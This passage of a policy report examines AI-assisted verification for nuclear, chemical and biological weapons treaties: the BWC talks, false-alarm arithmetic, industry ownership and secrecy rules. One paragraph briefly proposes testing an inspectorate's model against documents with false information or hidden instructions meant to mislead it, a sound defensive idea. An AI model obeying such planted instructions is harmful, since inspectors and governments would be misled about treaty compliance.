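The last term is how likely a set of events was to begin with, given how often earthquakes occur in each region. The middle term is how well those events would explain what every station recorded. A large explosion is therefore less likely if a nearby station should have picked it up but recorded nothing. In the developers' tests, NET-VISA missed about 60% fewer events than the existing software and found some that the analysts had missed. Since 2018 the organisation has used it to suggest extra events for analysts to check.

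The developers could measure this improvement by checking results against the very large number of earthquakes and other events that analysts have reviewed. Nuclear inspectors have no similar collection of known thefts.

The WHO's Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources system gathers news articles, official notices and other public reports. Its software groups them by disease and place and removes many of the duplicates, and analysts read the rest. On 31 December 2019, the system picked up a report of unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. HealthMap, an automated system in Boston, had sent an alert the night before but rated it only three out of five for seriousness.

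Both systems found the news soon after publication. But doctors in Wuhan had already been treating patients for some time, and software that reads public reports could not detect cases that nobody had reported. The case also shows that noticing an outbreak is easier than recognising how serious it will become. One outbreak is not enough to judge accuracy, and a fair test would also have to count false alarms.

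These organisations could share secure computers, software testers and supplier contracts, but not one AI model for everything, because a model that matches seismic waves is no use for reading news about pneumonia.

### The American proposal for the BWC

Trump's announcement of September 2025 took less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech. He blamed "reckless experiments overseas" for the COVID pandemic and said many countries were still doing very risky research on pathogens. He said his administration would therefore lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust", and he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. He did not say what data the system would use, who would run it or what would happen when it found something suspicious.

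The announcement was a surprise because the United States had rejected a draft verification protocol in 2001 and had been reluctant to discuss the subject since. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin spokesman, called the idea "brilliant in itself" and suggested that states negotiate it and write it into international agreements, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Could bioweapons be center of gravity for US-Russia talks?*. His answer was unusually friendly, given that Russia had long accused the United States, without proof, of developing biological weapons in Ukraine.

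Russia was less helpful at the treaty's own meetings. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025) explains that Russia's objections to how observers take part had prevented the parties from holding a substantive annual meeting since 2022. In December 2025 Russia blocked the agenda again, and the meeting ended after one day.

On that day, 15 December, American officials held a lunchtime event in Geneva to explain the proposal. UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), the flyer on the website of the UN's disarmament office, promised a discussion of three questions, the first of which was "What exactly is AI?" Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, listed several ways in which AI could help:

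- improve the treaty's yearly declarations and help governments to fill them in
- flag research that might be a problem
- watch supply chains, detect a biological incident early and help trace who caused it
- improve the screening of DNA orders

Most of these would help a government carry out its own duties. Flagging research and tracing an attack come closest to checking on another state. DiNanno mentioned verification at the end of his speech but did not connect it to AI.

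Jean Pascal Zanders, a disarmament researcher who has attended the treaty's meetings for 29 years, described the event in The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026). He had expected a working paper or at least a concept note, but the Americans provided neither. The other speakers, from the departments of War, Health and Energy, mostly described general uses of AI, such as developing vaccines. Someone from a non-governmental organisation asked how AI could be prepared for verification, how anyone would make sure it worked, and how to stop confidence in it from eroding. The speakers avoided these questions. Zanders concluded that Trump had no concrete system in mind.

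His criticism is hard to rebut with evidence from that event. The American interventions that CBW Events recorded at the treaty talks in August 2026 dealt with other matters, such as who may pay into a trust fund. The White House also has few people to work out a plan. It had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of Joe Biden's term and now relies on a handful, including a part-time RAND employee and a junior fellow without access to classified information, according to UNN's *Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological weapons* (2026), citing the Washington Post.

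Others doubt that AI could do the job even with a detailed plan. According to a commentary published by Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think-tank, AI works with information people have written down or measured, while past weapons programmes also depended on tacit knowledge. AI is also poor at inferring intent, and a hostile government could feed it false information.

The more hopeful commentators expect less of the technology. NTI welcomed the attention from a head of state and called the use of advanced technology a promising step. Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, argued that diplomats should treat the speech as a political opening and stop picking apart its technical content. They could, for example, ask the United States to supply AI tools to poorer countries for medical research and for preparing their declarations. Trump might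 like exporting American technology, and those countries have long asked for more help. Fluegel warned in early December 2025 that the opening might soon close, and the Geneva event did little to keep it open.

The most practical suggestion is the one-year voluntary trial proposed in Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*. AI would compare states' declarations under the treaty with public information such as scientific papers, patents and purchasing notices. If a laboratory suddenly stopped publishing, or began buying equipment for very dangerous pathogens, an analyst would look into it. The state concerned would receive the reasons in writing and have time to reply. If questions remained, other parties could use the treaty's existing consultation process, and governments would still judge compliance.

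### The treaty talks in December 2026

The parties to the BWC have not agreed on any verification system that AI could assist. Since the 2022 review conference, a working group has been preparing recommendations on seven subjects, including verification, scientific advice and help with peaceful biology. By the end of its December 2025 session, delegates had agreed on about half of the draft report. By the end of August 2026, they had agreed on 93.5%, including text accepted only informally. If the report as a whole fails, no party has to stand by the parts it accepted.

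The delegates agree that the next review conference, in 2027, should set up a new group on compliance and verification, open to all parties, but they disagree about its scope. According to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the United States wanted the group to focus on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require parties to destroy any they have. Many delegations wanted a wider scope, and some would include Article X, which covers access to biology for peaceful purposes.

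States also disagree about whether the new group should consider legally binding measures. Several insist that verification cannot work without legal force, while the United States raised questions about the phrase "legally binding" in August, as CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports. This matters for any AI system because a purely voluntary one would have only public information and whatever governments chose to provide.

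Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and a week before the August session their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely on several subjects, including the treaty. Export controls are another obstacle. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a dispute between states that want easier access to biological materials and technology and states that want to keep the right to refuse it.

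At the start of December 2026 the outcome is still open. The working group's tenth and last session runs from 7 to 11 December, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*. The parties' annual meeting follows on 14–16 December and is due to set the dates of the 2027 review conference. At best, that conference would create a group to discuss verification, so an agreed system is probably years away. If the talks fail, many states may not want to pay for another four years of them. The next review conference after 2027 is not due until 2032.

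### The false-alarm problem

Like Anthropic's nuclear classifier, a system that looks for rare violations could raise more false alarms than true ones. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that AI reviews 10,000 laboratories and plants, of which 5 are violating the treaty. If it catches 95% of the violators and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will flag about 5 violators and 100 compliant sites.

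| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violators | about 5 | about 0 | 5 |
| Others | about 100 | about 9,895 | 9,995 |

The system raises about 105 alarms, and about 5 are true. A flagged facility therefore has less than a one-in-20 chance of being a violator, even though the system sounds very accurate. For half of the alarms to be true, the system would have to wrongly flag only about one in 2,100 innocent facilities.

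Whether 100 false alarms are too many depends on what follows an alarm. Inspectors who visited 105 facilities at random would have only about a 5% chance of reaching a violator, so the list would make their visits roughly 90 times as productive. A biological inspectorate that matched the OPCW's 210 industry inspections a year could visit every flagged facility and, if a visit could show whether a facility was in violation, clear the innocent ones.

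AI software that flags possible treaty violations could be useful to an inspectorate, which could investigate each alarm. But the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so each alarm would leave governments with an unresolved suspicion about another government. A hundred false alarms could damage the treaty, especially if a hostile state made them public.

If a second check had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first, it would leave four or five violators and only about one innocent facility flagged. In practice, the two checks would often make the same mistakes. For example, a vaccine plant that works with anthrax for legitimate reasons could look suspicious both times.

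The false alarms would also be spread unevenly between countries. Georgetown Security Studies Review reports that 113 parties submitted declarations in the support unit's 2025 count and that 74 of them restricted access. That leaves public declarations from 39 of the 189 parties, or about one in five. A system that used only public data would examine the most open states closely and the others very little, which would give governments a reason to publish less. Other parties can read the restricted declarations, so an official system could use them if the parties agreed.

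Nobody knows whether a system would catch 95% of violators. If developers tested it on 20 past weapons programmes and it caught all of them, they could say with 95% confidence only that it catches more than about 86% of such programmes. Historians have detailed records of far fewer than 20, and according to the American flyer itself, today's programmes don't look like those of earlier decades. The false-alarm rate would be easier to estimate because legal laboratories are plentiful.

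### Buying tools from the companies under supervision

An inspectorate can often avoid depending on the big AI companies. University researchers developed the original NET-VISA, and a program that recognises fuel casks does not need a frontier model. Avoiding dependence is harder when inspectors need to read declarations, scientific papers and purchasing notices in many languages, because large language models are the obvious tool. An institution that governed AI as well as biology would supervise many of the companies that make these models.

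Such an institution might hesitate to suspend a company whose model its analysts used every day, which is one way it could be captured by industry. The supplier would also have some control over the inspectors' work. It could change which laboratories the system flagged by updating its model, perhaps without meaning to. Its safety filters could block questions that inspectors have to ask about pathogens, as other models' filters blocked Hugging Face's investigators. And if investigators suspected that someone had used a company's chatbot to plan an outbreak, they would not want to rely on that company's software to check.

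Governments already depend on AI developers for some of their knowledge. UNN reports that OpenAI recently briefed the White House and about six federal agencies on biological threats. The briefings make sense because the company probably knows more than anyone else about what its models can do, but governments still need officials who can check what it tells them.

An inspectorate could reduce the supplier's control by running an open-weight model on its own computers and deciding when to change versions. The model could still have a hidden flaw, so the inspectorate would have to test it on cases the supplier had never seen, including documents with false information or hidden instructions meant to mislead it. The inspectorate could also compare models from rival countries. A warning from both an American and a Chinese model would be harder to dismiss as one country's trick, although the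 two might make the same mistakes if they were trained on much of the same text.

Testing the software would not be enough to win every government's trust. The test-ban organisation does better by giving its member states the stations' data as well as its own analysis, and leaving them to judge whether an event was a nuclear test. A government that distrusts NET-VISA can run other software on the same signals. The BWC's parties could likewise run their own software on their declarations, which they can already read. Doing the same with the IAEA's pictures would be much harder, because the agency has promised to keep them confidential.

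A shared service could test language models for all the inspection and disease surveillance bodies, since finding a model's weaknesses takes much the same skills whether it is used to analyse reports on reactors or outbreaks. This service should be separate from any agency that regulates AI developers, so that the regulator is not also their customer. In the United States, for example, the Air Force buys aircraft from Boeing, while a different agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, certifies Boeing's airliners. AI's usefulness as a tool is therefore a reason for inspectorates to cooperate, but also a reason to regulate AI in a separate organisation.

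## Who owns the technology and how widely it is used

Even inspectors with good instruments need a site's owner to let them in. Enrichment plants usually belong to governments, vaccine factories to companies, and AI data centres to a few very large firms. These owners want different things from a treaty and have different ways of refusing one.

Nuclear technology, biotechnology and AI differ mainly in how many people use them for harmless purposes that a strict rule would disrupt, and in who can take the step that makes a catastrophe possible, such as enriching uranium, growing a pathogen or training a very capable AI model.

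### Counting the owners

Nuclear technology has many harmless uses, including electricity and cancer treatment, but hardly anyone outside government needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Private companies own many power reactors, especially in the United States, but governments own or strictly license the plants that could make bomb material. Only nine states have nuclear weapons.

Chemical technology is more widely used. FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* points out that the treaty can apply even to makers of ballpoint pens, because certain ink solvents can also be used to make mustard gas.

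There are so many biological facilities that governments have struggled to list them. Donald Mahley, the American negotiator on biological weapons, said in 2001 that relevant facilities in the United States alone numbered "in the thousands, if not the tens of thousands", and that they often changed (USINFO, *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001). The BWC's yearly declarations cannot provide a current world total because many parties do not submit them.

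People use AI for almost any work that involves reading, writing or calculating, but perhaps only ten companies, nearly all American or Chinese, train models close to the frontier. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power and China about 15%. Only 30 countries have public cloud centres with chips suited to AI.

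| Technology | Legitimate use | Who controls the dangerous capability | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | Wide, but few uses need weapons-grade material | Governments and companies they license | Nine nuclear-armed states; inspectors visited over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024 (IAEA) |
| Life sciences | Medicine, farming, food, research | Universities, companies, hospitals, governments | Thousands or tens of thousands of US sites in 2001 (USINFO) |
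| Closed frontier AI | Almost any office or research work | Private developers | Perhaps ten |
| Open-weight AI | The same | Anyone with a copy and enough chips | Over two million public models on Hugging Face by 2025, many of them variants (Gomes) |

### What happens when developers publish the weights

The count of ten holds only while developers keep their models' weights private. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months. If a closed model first gave real help with a dangerous task in January, a comparable model that anyone could download might appear around May, so rules for the closed developers would have delayed public access to that help by about four months.

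The lag for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter than the overall figure. The largest open models still need dozens of expensive chips, so most people could not run them at home, but people already run compressed versions of smaller models on ordinary computers. Gomes cites a finding by the British AI Security Institute that training a model on a few dozen examples can remove its safeguards within minutes.

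Before a model's weights are published, a handful of people decide who may use it, much as a government decides what happens to its plutonium. Afterwards AI looks more like biology, because people in every country can own copies and nobody can recall them. An institution that wanted to use AI's concentrated ownership would therefore have to influence the decision to publish.

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, warns against only restricting the publication of model weights. Countries that cannot train their own models depend on open ones, and if they lose access, their people may turn to unsupervised suppliers. He would build safeguards into chips and create a body with a role like the IAEA's. His best evidence that people get round restrictions is a network, since broken up by American prosecutors, that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between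 October 2024 and May 2025. This is weaker evidence about what people would do if developers stopped publishing weights, since they can't smuggle a model that nobody has released or stolen.

### How ownership shapes a treaty

Only states sign treaties. A state that owns a plant must itself keep the promises it makes about it, but if a company owns the plant, the government needs a domestic law to make the company comply. In the United States, that law must respect the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches of private property.

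Member states pay the inspectors, but a site's owner pays for the paperwork, staff time and any interruption to its work. A government that owns the site can weigh these costs against its own security. A company gets no more security from the treaty than its competitors do, so it has a reason to keep inspections light.

Ownership also affects who sits on the governing board. Wasil and colleagues note that 13 of the 35 seats on the IAEA's board go to states with advanced nuclear technology. The OPCW's council has 41 seats and reserves some in each region for the states with the most advanced chemical industries. A similar rule for AI would give seats first to the United States and China. Germany has a very large chemical industry but no leading AI developer, so its claim to a seat would be strong on the OPCW's council but weak on an AI board.

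Refusing inspections is simplest when a state owns all the technology. Iran's government could shut inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites by its own decision. Private owners can lobby negotiators, try to persuade a parliament to reject the treaty, or refuse to let inspectors in. Whether they do so depends a good deal on how the negotiators treat them, as two treaties from the 1990s show.

### How chemical companies helped write their own inspections

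In the 1980s, the governments negotiating a chemical weapons ban in Geneva wanted inspectors to enter private factories. The large chemical companies were divided over whether to accept this. They were also under some pressure, because observers had linked the spread of chemical weapons to private sales that governments often could not control.

In September 1989 Australia invited governments and companies to a conference in Canberra on chemical weapons. Hawke (1989), then Australia's prime minister, counted 65 governments there. Representatives of 95% of the world's chemical producers pledged to support a ban on the weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*. The Indian defence institute IDSA (2012) judges that support from industry and civil society was critical to many countries' later decisions to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention.

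Fred Webber, who led the American Chemical Manufacturers Association, told the Senate that his industry had started with many doubts about the treaty, but had then helped to write the rules for inspections and record-keeping and tested them "over and over again", as FAS's *Industry, business support CWC* records. Governments also held trial inspections on their own territory, which, according to the Italian institute IAI, gave negotiators a great deal of information they could use to improve the draft.

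One product of this work was "managed access", which Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues (2000), in *Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States*, describe:

1. The inspectors and the host government negotiate what the inspectors will do and which parts of the site they will enter.
2. The government may protect confidential things, for example by covering a piece of equipment.
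3. If it keeps something hidden, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way.

Webber's association represented over 90% of American capacity for basic chemicals. When the Senate took up the treaty in 1997, supporters expected it to affect about 2,000 companies, according to FAS's *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. The National Center for Public Policy Research, which opposed the treaty, warned in *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) that as many as 8,000 companies might face new reporting duties and that most of those affected knew little about it. The Senate approved the treaty that April.

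Chemical companies had a commercial reason to want the treaty approved, because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay outside. Webber warned that the industry, which exported $60 billion a year, could lose hundreds of millions of dollars in overseas sales, according to FAS's *Business backs the CWC*. A conference paper, *The Relationship Between Scientists, Industry and US Chemical and Biological Weapons Policy* (2007), calls the industry's contribution tremendous and presents it as a rare case of companies pursuing "more enlightened ends" than profit. The export figures suggest that the treaty also served their profits. Negotiators of an AI treaty could not count on public spirit alone, but they could try to give companies a similar commercial reason to support it.

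### Why the biological protocol collapsed

The Clinton administration hoped to repeat the success. The US Senate's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* records that the administration was working with other countries to extend the BWC by drawing on the CWC's verification system. Talks on a protocol, a legally binding addition to the BWC, began in 1995.

The draft had three main parts. Each year, states would declare facilities that could produce weapons. A state that suspected another of cheating could ask for a challenge investigation. Inspectors would also visit some sites without any accusation, either to encourage openness or to clear up questions about a declaration.

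Klotz and colleagues included representatives of PhRMA, the American drug companies' association, and of the Federation of American Scientists. Both groups accepted declarations and challenge investigations, but they disagreed about the visits without an accusation. The scientists thought these visits were essential, while the companies thought the risk to their trade secrets and reputations outweighed the benefit. Both groups wanted American law to let a site's manager, not a government official, decide what inspectors could see. They also wanted companies to approve any declaration about their facilities before the government submitted it.

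Companies had some reason to be wary. In 1994 Russian officials visited a Pfizer plant in Indiana in an exchange between Russia, Britain and the United States, and the State Department handled the visit badly. When negotiators later circulated a paper on "clarification visits", the heads of PhRMA and two other industry associations wrote to President Clinton's national security adviser to oppose it, as Seachrist reported for BioWorld, a trade news service.

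PhRMA and one of those associations, the Biotechnology Industry Organization, had supported the CWC, so a general dislike of inspectors cannot explain their position. They had more to lose under the BWC, because a single strain of bacteria can represent a large part of a company's investment, and someone could carry a sample away.

By 2001 the negotiators had a 343-page draft full of disputed passages, and their chairman, Tibor Tóth, produced a 218-page compromise. On 25 July Mahley announced that the United States could not support it, even with changes. He argued that chemical plants able to make weapons ingredients are fairly few and easy to recognise, so inspectors can visit each one regularly, but that biological sites are too numerous to list. He expected inspectors to visit a random sample of an almost random list, mostly in countries unlikely to cheat. They would learn little about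 the countries that did cheat, but might expose American business secrets and defences against biological weapons.

Mahley thus described the visits as too weak to catch a violator and too intrusive for an honest company. Both could be true, since an honest company answers questions and a violator cleans up before the visit. But by this reasoning hardly any routine inspection would be worth having, and he said that even the most intrusive checks physically possible would not give useful, complete information. He was less critical of challenge investigations, accepting at his press conference the same day that they could have some value if aimed at particular suspicions, though not within this protocol (USINFO, *Mahley News Conference on Biological Weapons Protocol*, 2001).

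Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* cites an official close to the talks who said that no other country at the session opposed the protocol. The group worked by consensus, so the United States could block the protocol alone. The delegates then could not agree on a report of their work because they disagreed about whether it should blame the United States.

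Mahley denied that drug companies had lobbied the government into its decision, and the 2007 conference paper also concludes that they played a minor part. The Defense Department and the CIA had secret research of their own to protect. The companies probably mattered more earlier, when their demands helped weaken the proposed visits, which made it easier for officials to argue that the visits would not work.

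Ward argues in *The BWC Protocol* (2004) that the talks would have failed even without the American refusal. Russia wanted to set the quantities of pathogens a state could hold without suspicion. Iran, India, Pakistan and China wanted to abolish the Australia Group, in which mostly Western countries agree on export controls. Each could have blocked consensus until it got its way. Ward may be right, but the United States refused before anyone could find out. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy in Clinton's White House, wrote that his administration would have embraced the protocol.

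Some drug and biotechnology experts later tried to follow the chemical industry's example. CSIS, a Washington think-tank, brought together more than a dozen senior industry scientists and managers to plan trial inspections for the BWC, but by then there was no draft protocol to test the inspections for.

### Which industry AI developers resemble

AI developers in 2026 have behaved like each industry at different times. Their voluntary testing agreements with the American and British institutes are a little like the chemical companies' trial inspections. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen an AI law that it once opposed, which is perhaps similar to the chemical companies' change of position around 1989.

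In handling the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI decided which days the outside investigators would examine, which was closer to what drug companies wanted in 2000. A company that agrees to tests by its own government might still refuse an inspector from a rival state.

Like drug companies, AI developers have reason to fear inspections, because a visitor could copy their most valuable property, the model weights. Their data centres are more like chemical plants, because an inspector can count the chips without copying anything valuable. Developers would therefore probably accept chip counts well before they accept inspections of their weights.

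An AI developer's most capable model may be both its main product and the thing a treaty would need to limit. By contrast, chemical companies did not depend on selling nerve gas, so a ban on it cost them little, and drug companies do not sell anthrax as a weapon. An AI developer might welcome rules on testing and reporting that its competitors also had to follow, but still resist a limit on how capable its next model could be.

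The small number of developers should make an AI version of the Canberra conference easier to arrange. Chemical companies also had an incentive to cooperate because they risked losing trade, a threat that does not yet have a global equivalent in AI. Governments could create one by closing their markets to developers from countries outside an agreement. That would have less effect on open-weight models, which people can download without buying anything.

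### Best efforts, weakest participants and sums

The economist Scott Barrett sorts global problems by whose effort decides the result. He sets out three types in Resources' *why we need to focus on global public goods*. If *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the efforts of *n* countries, the results are:

- best single effort: max(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)
- weakest participant: min(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ)
- sum of efforts: *x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ

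Suppose three countries make efforts of 9, 5 and 1. The best effort is 9, the weakest is 1 and the sum is 15. If the third country raises its effort from 1 to 2, the best effort stays the same, the weakest doubles and the sum rises only to 16.

Deflecting an asteroid takes one successful attempt, and Barrett thinks a single country would have enough reason to pay for it alone. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest participant, because the disease could have spread again from any country that still had it. The last naturally occurring case was in Somalia in 1977. Climate change depends on everyone's total emissions.

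AI Impacts (2016) reproduces Barrett's fuller list, which includes mutual restraint problems, where countries have to refrain from doing something, such as using nuclear weapons. AI Impacts treats the technical work of making AI safe as a best-effort problem, and a race between governments for powerful AI as a mutual restraint problem. Several of the other classifications below extend this reasoning.

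| Hazard | What has to happen | What decides the result | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | Deflect the object | Best single effort | One or a few space powers |
| Pandemics | Eradicate a disease | Weakest participant | Every country |
| Pandemics | Develop a vaccine | Best single effort | A few countries with strong research |
| Biological weapons | Keep pathogens and DNA from attackers | Weakest participant | Every country with suitable laboratories or suppliers |
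| Chemical weapons | Make and use none | Mutual restraint | Every country with a chemical industry |
| Nuclear weapons | Acquire and use none | Mutual restraint | Nuclear-armed states and those able to join them |
| Nuclear weapons | Guard the material | Weakest participant | Every state that holds it |
| AI | Find safety methods | Best single effort | Leading developers and researchers |
| AI | Avoid a reckless race | Mutual restraint | States with leading developers, and the developers |
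| AI | Keep dangerous weights from the public | Weakest participant | Every developer near the frontier |
| Volcanic winter | Store enough food | Mostly the sum of efforts | Large food producers first |

One set of membership rules would fit these problems badly. If every country had to approve an asteroid mission, a state with no rockets could hold up the one country able to launch it. A small club would suit the mission but be useless for eradicating a disease, because the disease might persist in a country outside the club. The United States and China could settle much of the AI race between them, but a developer in a third country could still publish dangerous model weights. The institution would also have to spend its money differently for each problem. For disease eradication it should pay for work in the poorest countries, while for AI safety research it might get the best results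 from a few teams in rich ones.

Barrett's categories predict countries' incentives better than their behaviour. A review of his book *Why Cooperate?* points out that countries may undersupply even a best-effort good, because each leader would like someone else to pay. Smallpox eradication nearly failed for lack of money, even though its benefits were more than 400 times its cost. AI Impacts assumed that governments would lead AI development. Companies lead it now, so the weakest participant could be a careless firm in a country that has signed every agreement. Adding member states would not solve that problem unless their governments controlled the firms.

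### Different rules under one roof

Supporters of an umbrella body can reply that its divisions need not have the same rules. The asteroid division could consist of space agencies, the disease division could admit every country, and the AI division could reserve seats for the states with the most computing power. This answers the objection about membership and favors an umbrella body over a full merger, but it does not explain why the divisions should belong to one institution at all.

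The shared parts of the institution would still need rules for choosing the director and dividing the budget. If every member had an equal vote, countries without AI developers could outvote countries with them on the AI division's funding. If votes depended on computing power, the AI powers could control spending on disease.

A similar dispute arose in the BWC protocol talks. Developing countries wanted the new organisation to help them with biosafety and training as well as carry out inspections. According to Ward, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, proposed in 1999 that inspectors make fewer randomly selected visits whenever requests for technical help exceeded the plan. With enough requests, there would have been no random visits that year. The founders of an umbrella body could guard against this by giving each division a fixed budget that the others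 could not use, a protection that separate organisations already have.

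## Conflicting rules on secrecy

Much of the case for an umbrella body depends on its divisions sharing files, which they could do even with separate budgets. The gaps between AI and biology arise mostly because one side lacks information that the other has. But people who work on nuclear weapons, biology and AI follow different secrecy rules, and some of these are national laws or treaty obligations that the head of a joint institution could not waive.

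### Nuclear weapon design

Nuclear weapons data are secret by default in the United States, while most other government documents become secret only when an official classifies them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 calls these data Restricted Data. The definition, given in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of plutonium and other "special nuclear material", and the use of that material to produce energy. *42 U.S.C. § 2162* allows officials to release such data only if publication poses no "undue risk to the common defense and security".

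The encyclopedia article *Restricted Data* explains that some people read "all data" to include information that no government agency created, which would make that information "born classified". In 1979 the government used the Act to get a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. An AI model could piece a design together in much the same way, so its answers might be Restricted Data even if its developer had never seen a secret document. This remains uncertain because the appeal court never ruled on Morland's case.

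Other rules stop the data from crossing borders. In Article I of the NPT, reproduced in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise not to "assist, encourage, or induce" other states to acquire nuclear weapons. The U.S. Code's *International cooperation* is more specific. It allows an ordinary cooperation agreement to cover data on reactors, safety and even the production of nuclear material, but not on the design or fabrication of weapons. Britain receives some weapons data under a separate 1958 agreement.

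This secrecy makes it harder for a state or terrorist group to skip years of design work. But it also means few outsiders can check weapons laboratories' claims, and international inspectors may have to recognise weapons work without having seen a weapon design.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists publish by default because other laboratories need the details to repeat an experiment and health agencies need early warning of new dangers. However, attackers can also read these papers.

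In 2011 the work of two research teams challenged this habit. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use to study how flu spreads among people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government, recommended that the published papers leave out details that would help someone copy the work. The journals Nature and Science agreed in principle, provided the government developed a way to get the full results to people who needed them, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*.

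In February 2012 the WHO advised full publication of both papers, as Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reported. The American board met again at the end of March and reversed its advice. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and a 12 to 6 vote to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further changes. The majority thought the revised papers would not soon help anyone misuse the virus, and that knowing the mutations might help health agencies watch for a pandemic. They also feared that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States held results back. The minority thought Fouchier's paper gave directly usable information and that disease surveillance was too weak to benefit from it soon.

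The board's members had read the same papers but disagreed about whether Fouchier's virus was still highly dangerous. Some of the new evidence stayed confidential, so outsiders could not fully check the board's reasoning, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. CIDRAP's *Biosecurity issues* reported that Fouchier also needed an export licence from the Dutch government before he could submit his paper to Science.

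An American board, the WHO, the Dutch government and two journals all had a say, and none could decide for the others. A single institution might have reached one decision sooner, but the flu researchers and security specialists would have had the same argument inside it.

The board also called for a secure way to give sensitive results to people with a legitimate need for them. A joint institution could provide this, though the Microsoft-led team that tested DNA-screening software in 2025 managed without one. It left its most sensitive data with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva that reviews requests for access.

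The U.S. government now tries to stop dangerous experiments before they produce papers. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the previous rules on dual-use research in July. It ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, such as work that makes a pathogen easier to spread or harder to treat and could seriously harm society. Its rules on publication are milder. Journals "could consider" a stricter review of borderline work, and a project's safety plan may include warning the publisher before the researchers submit a manuscript. A summary under the same title from ASPR (2026), the federal office for health emergencies, adds that the policy is not meant to impede publication. According to Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), the policy was due to take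 effect in mid-November, and some experts fear that it will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

Two parts of the White House policy on high-risk life sciences research would cause problems for a joint institution. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless a listed foreign country, institution or person is involved. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that a White House group will monitor this work. A team could therefore publish software that designs a virus but might not get federal money to make the virus. The policy also bars federal funding for biological research in "countries of concern". If Washington lists China, a joint institution could not use American federal money for biological work there, and might have to keep listed Chinese scientists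 off projects elsewhere.

### What AI companies publish and what they guard

AI has no single default on secrecy. Researchers publish many of their methods, and some companies publish their models' weights. Other companies guard their weights and training methods as trade secrets. The law protects a trade secret only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that shows its weights to too many people could lose its legal protection as well as its lead over competitors.

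Developers often publish summaries of their tests for dangerous abilities but hold back the questions. Published questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well without being more capable. A detailed question about a virus may also give readers a useful hint. Governments hold back results too. In June, the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments.

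A locked server both protects a company's profits and keeps a dangerous model from thieves. If the company refuses to let an inspector in, the inspector cannot easily tell which reason matters more. Secrecy also means that customers and other governments must trust much of what the company says about safety. Publishing the model's weights lets anyone check those claims but also remove the safeguards.

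AI model weights are a finished product, unlike a bomb design or a virology paper, so a thief needs only enough chips to run them.

### Three requests inside one institution

In an umbrella body with nuclear, biological and AI divisions, a Brazilian biologist might ask to see how the AI division tested a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, so that she could design a similar test for viruses. She could probably see the method and the overall score once American officials had cleared them. But the questions, the correct answers and the model's replies might contain weapon-design data, which American officials could not give her under an ordinary cooperation agreement. It is less clear that showing her the test would breach Article I, since it would contribute little to building a Brazilian bomb, but a cautious government would refuse anyway.

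The head of the institution might not be allowed to read the file either, because he or she could come from a country without nuclear weapons. Mohamed ElBaradei (Egypt), Yukiya Amano (Japan) and Rafael Grossi (Argentina), who led the IAEA in succession from 1997, all came from such countries.

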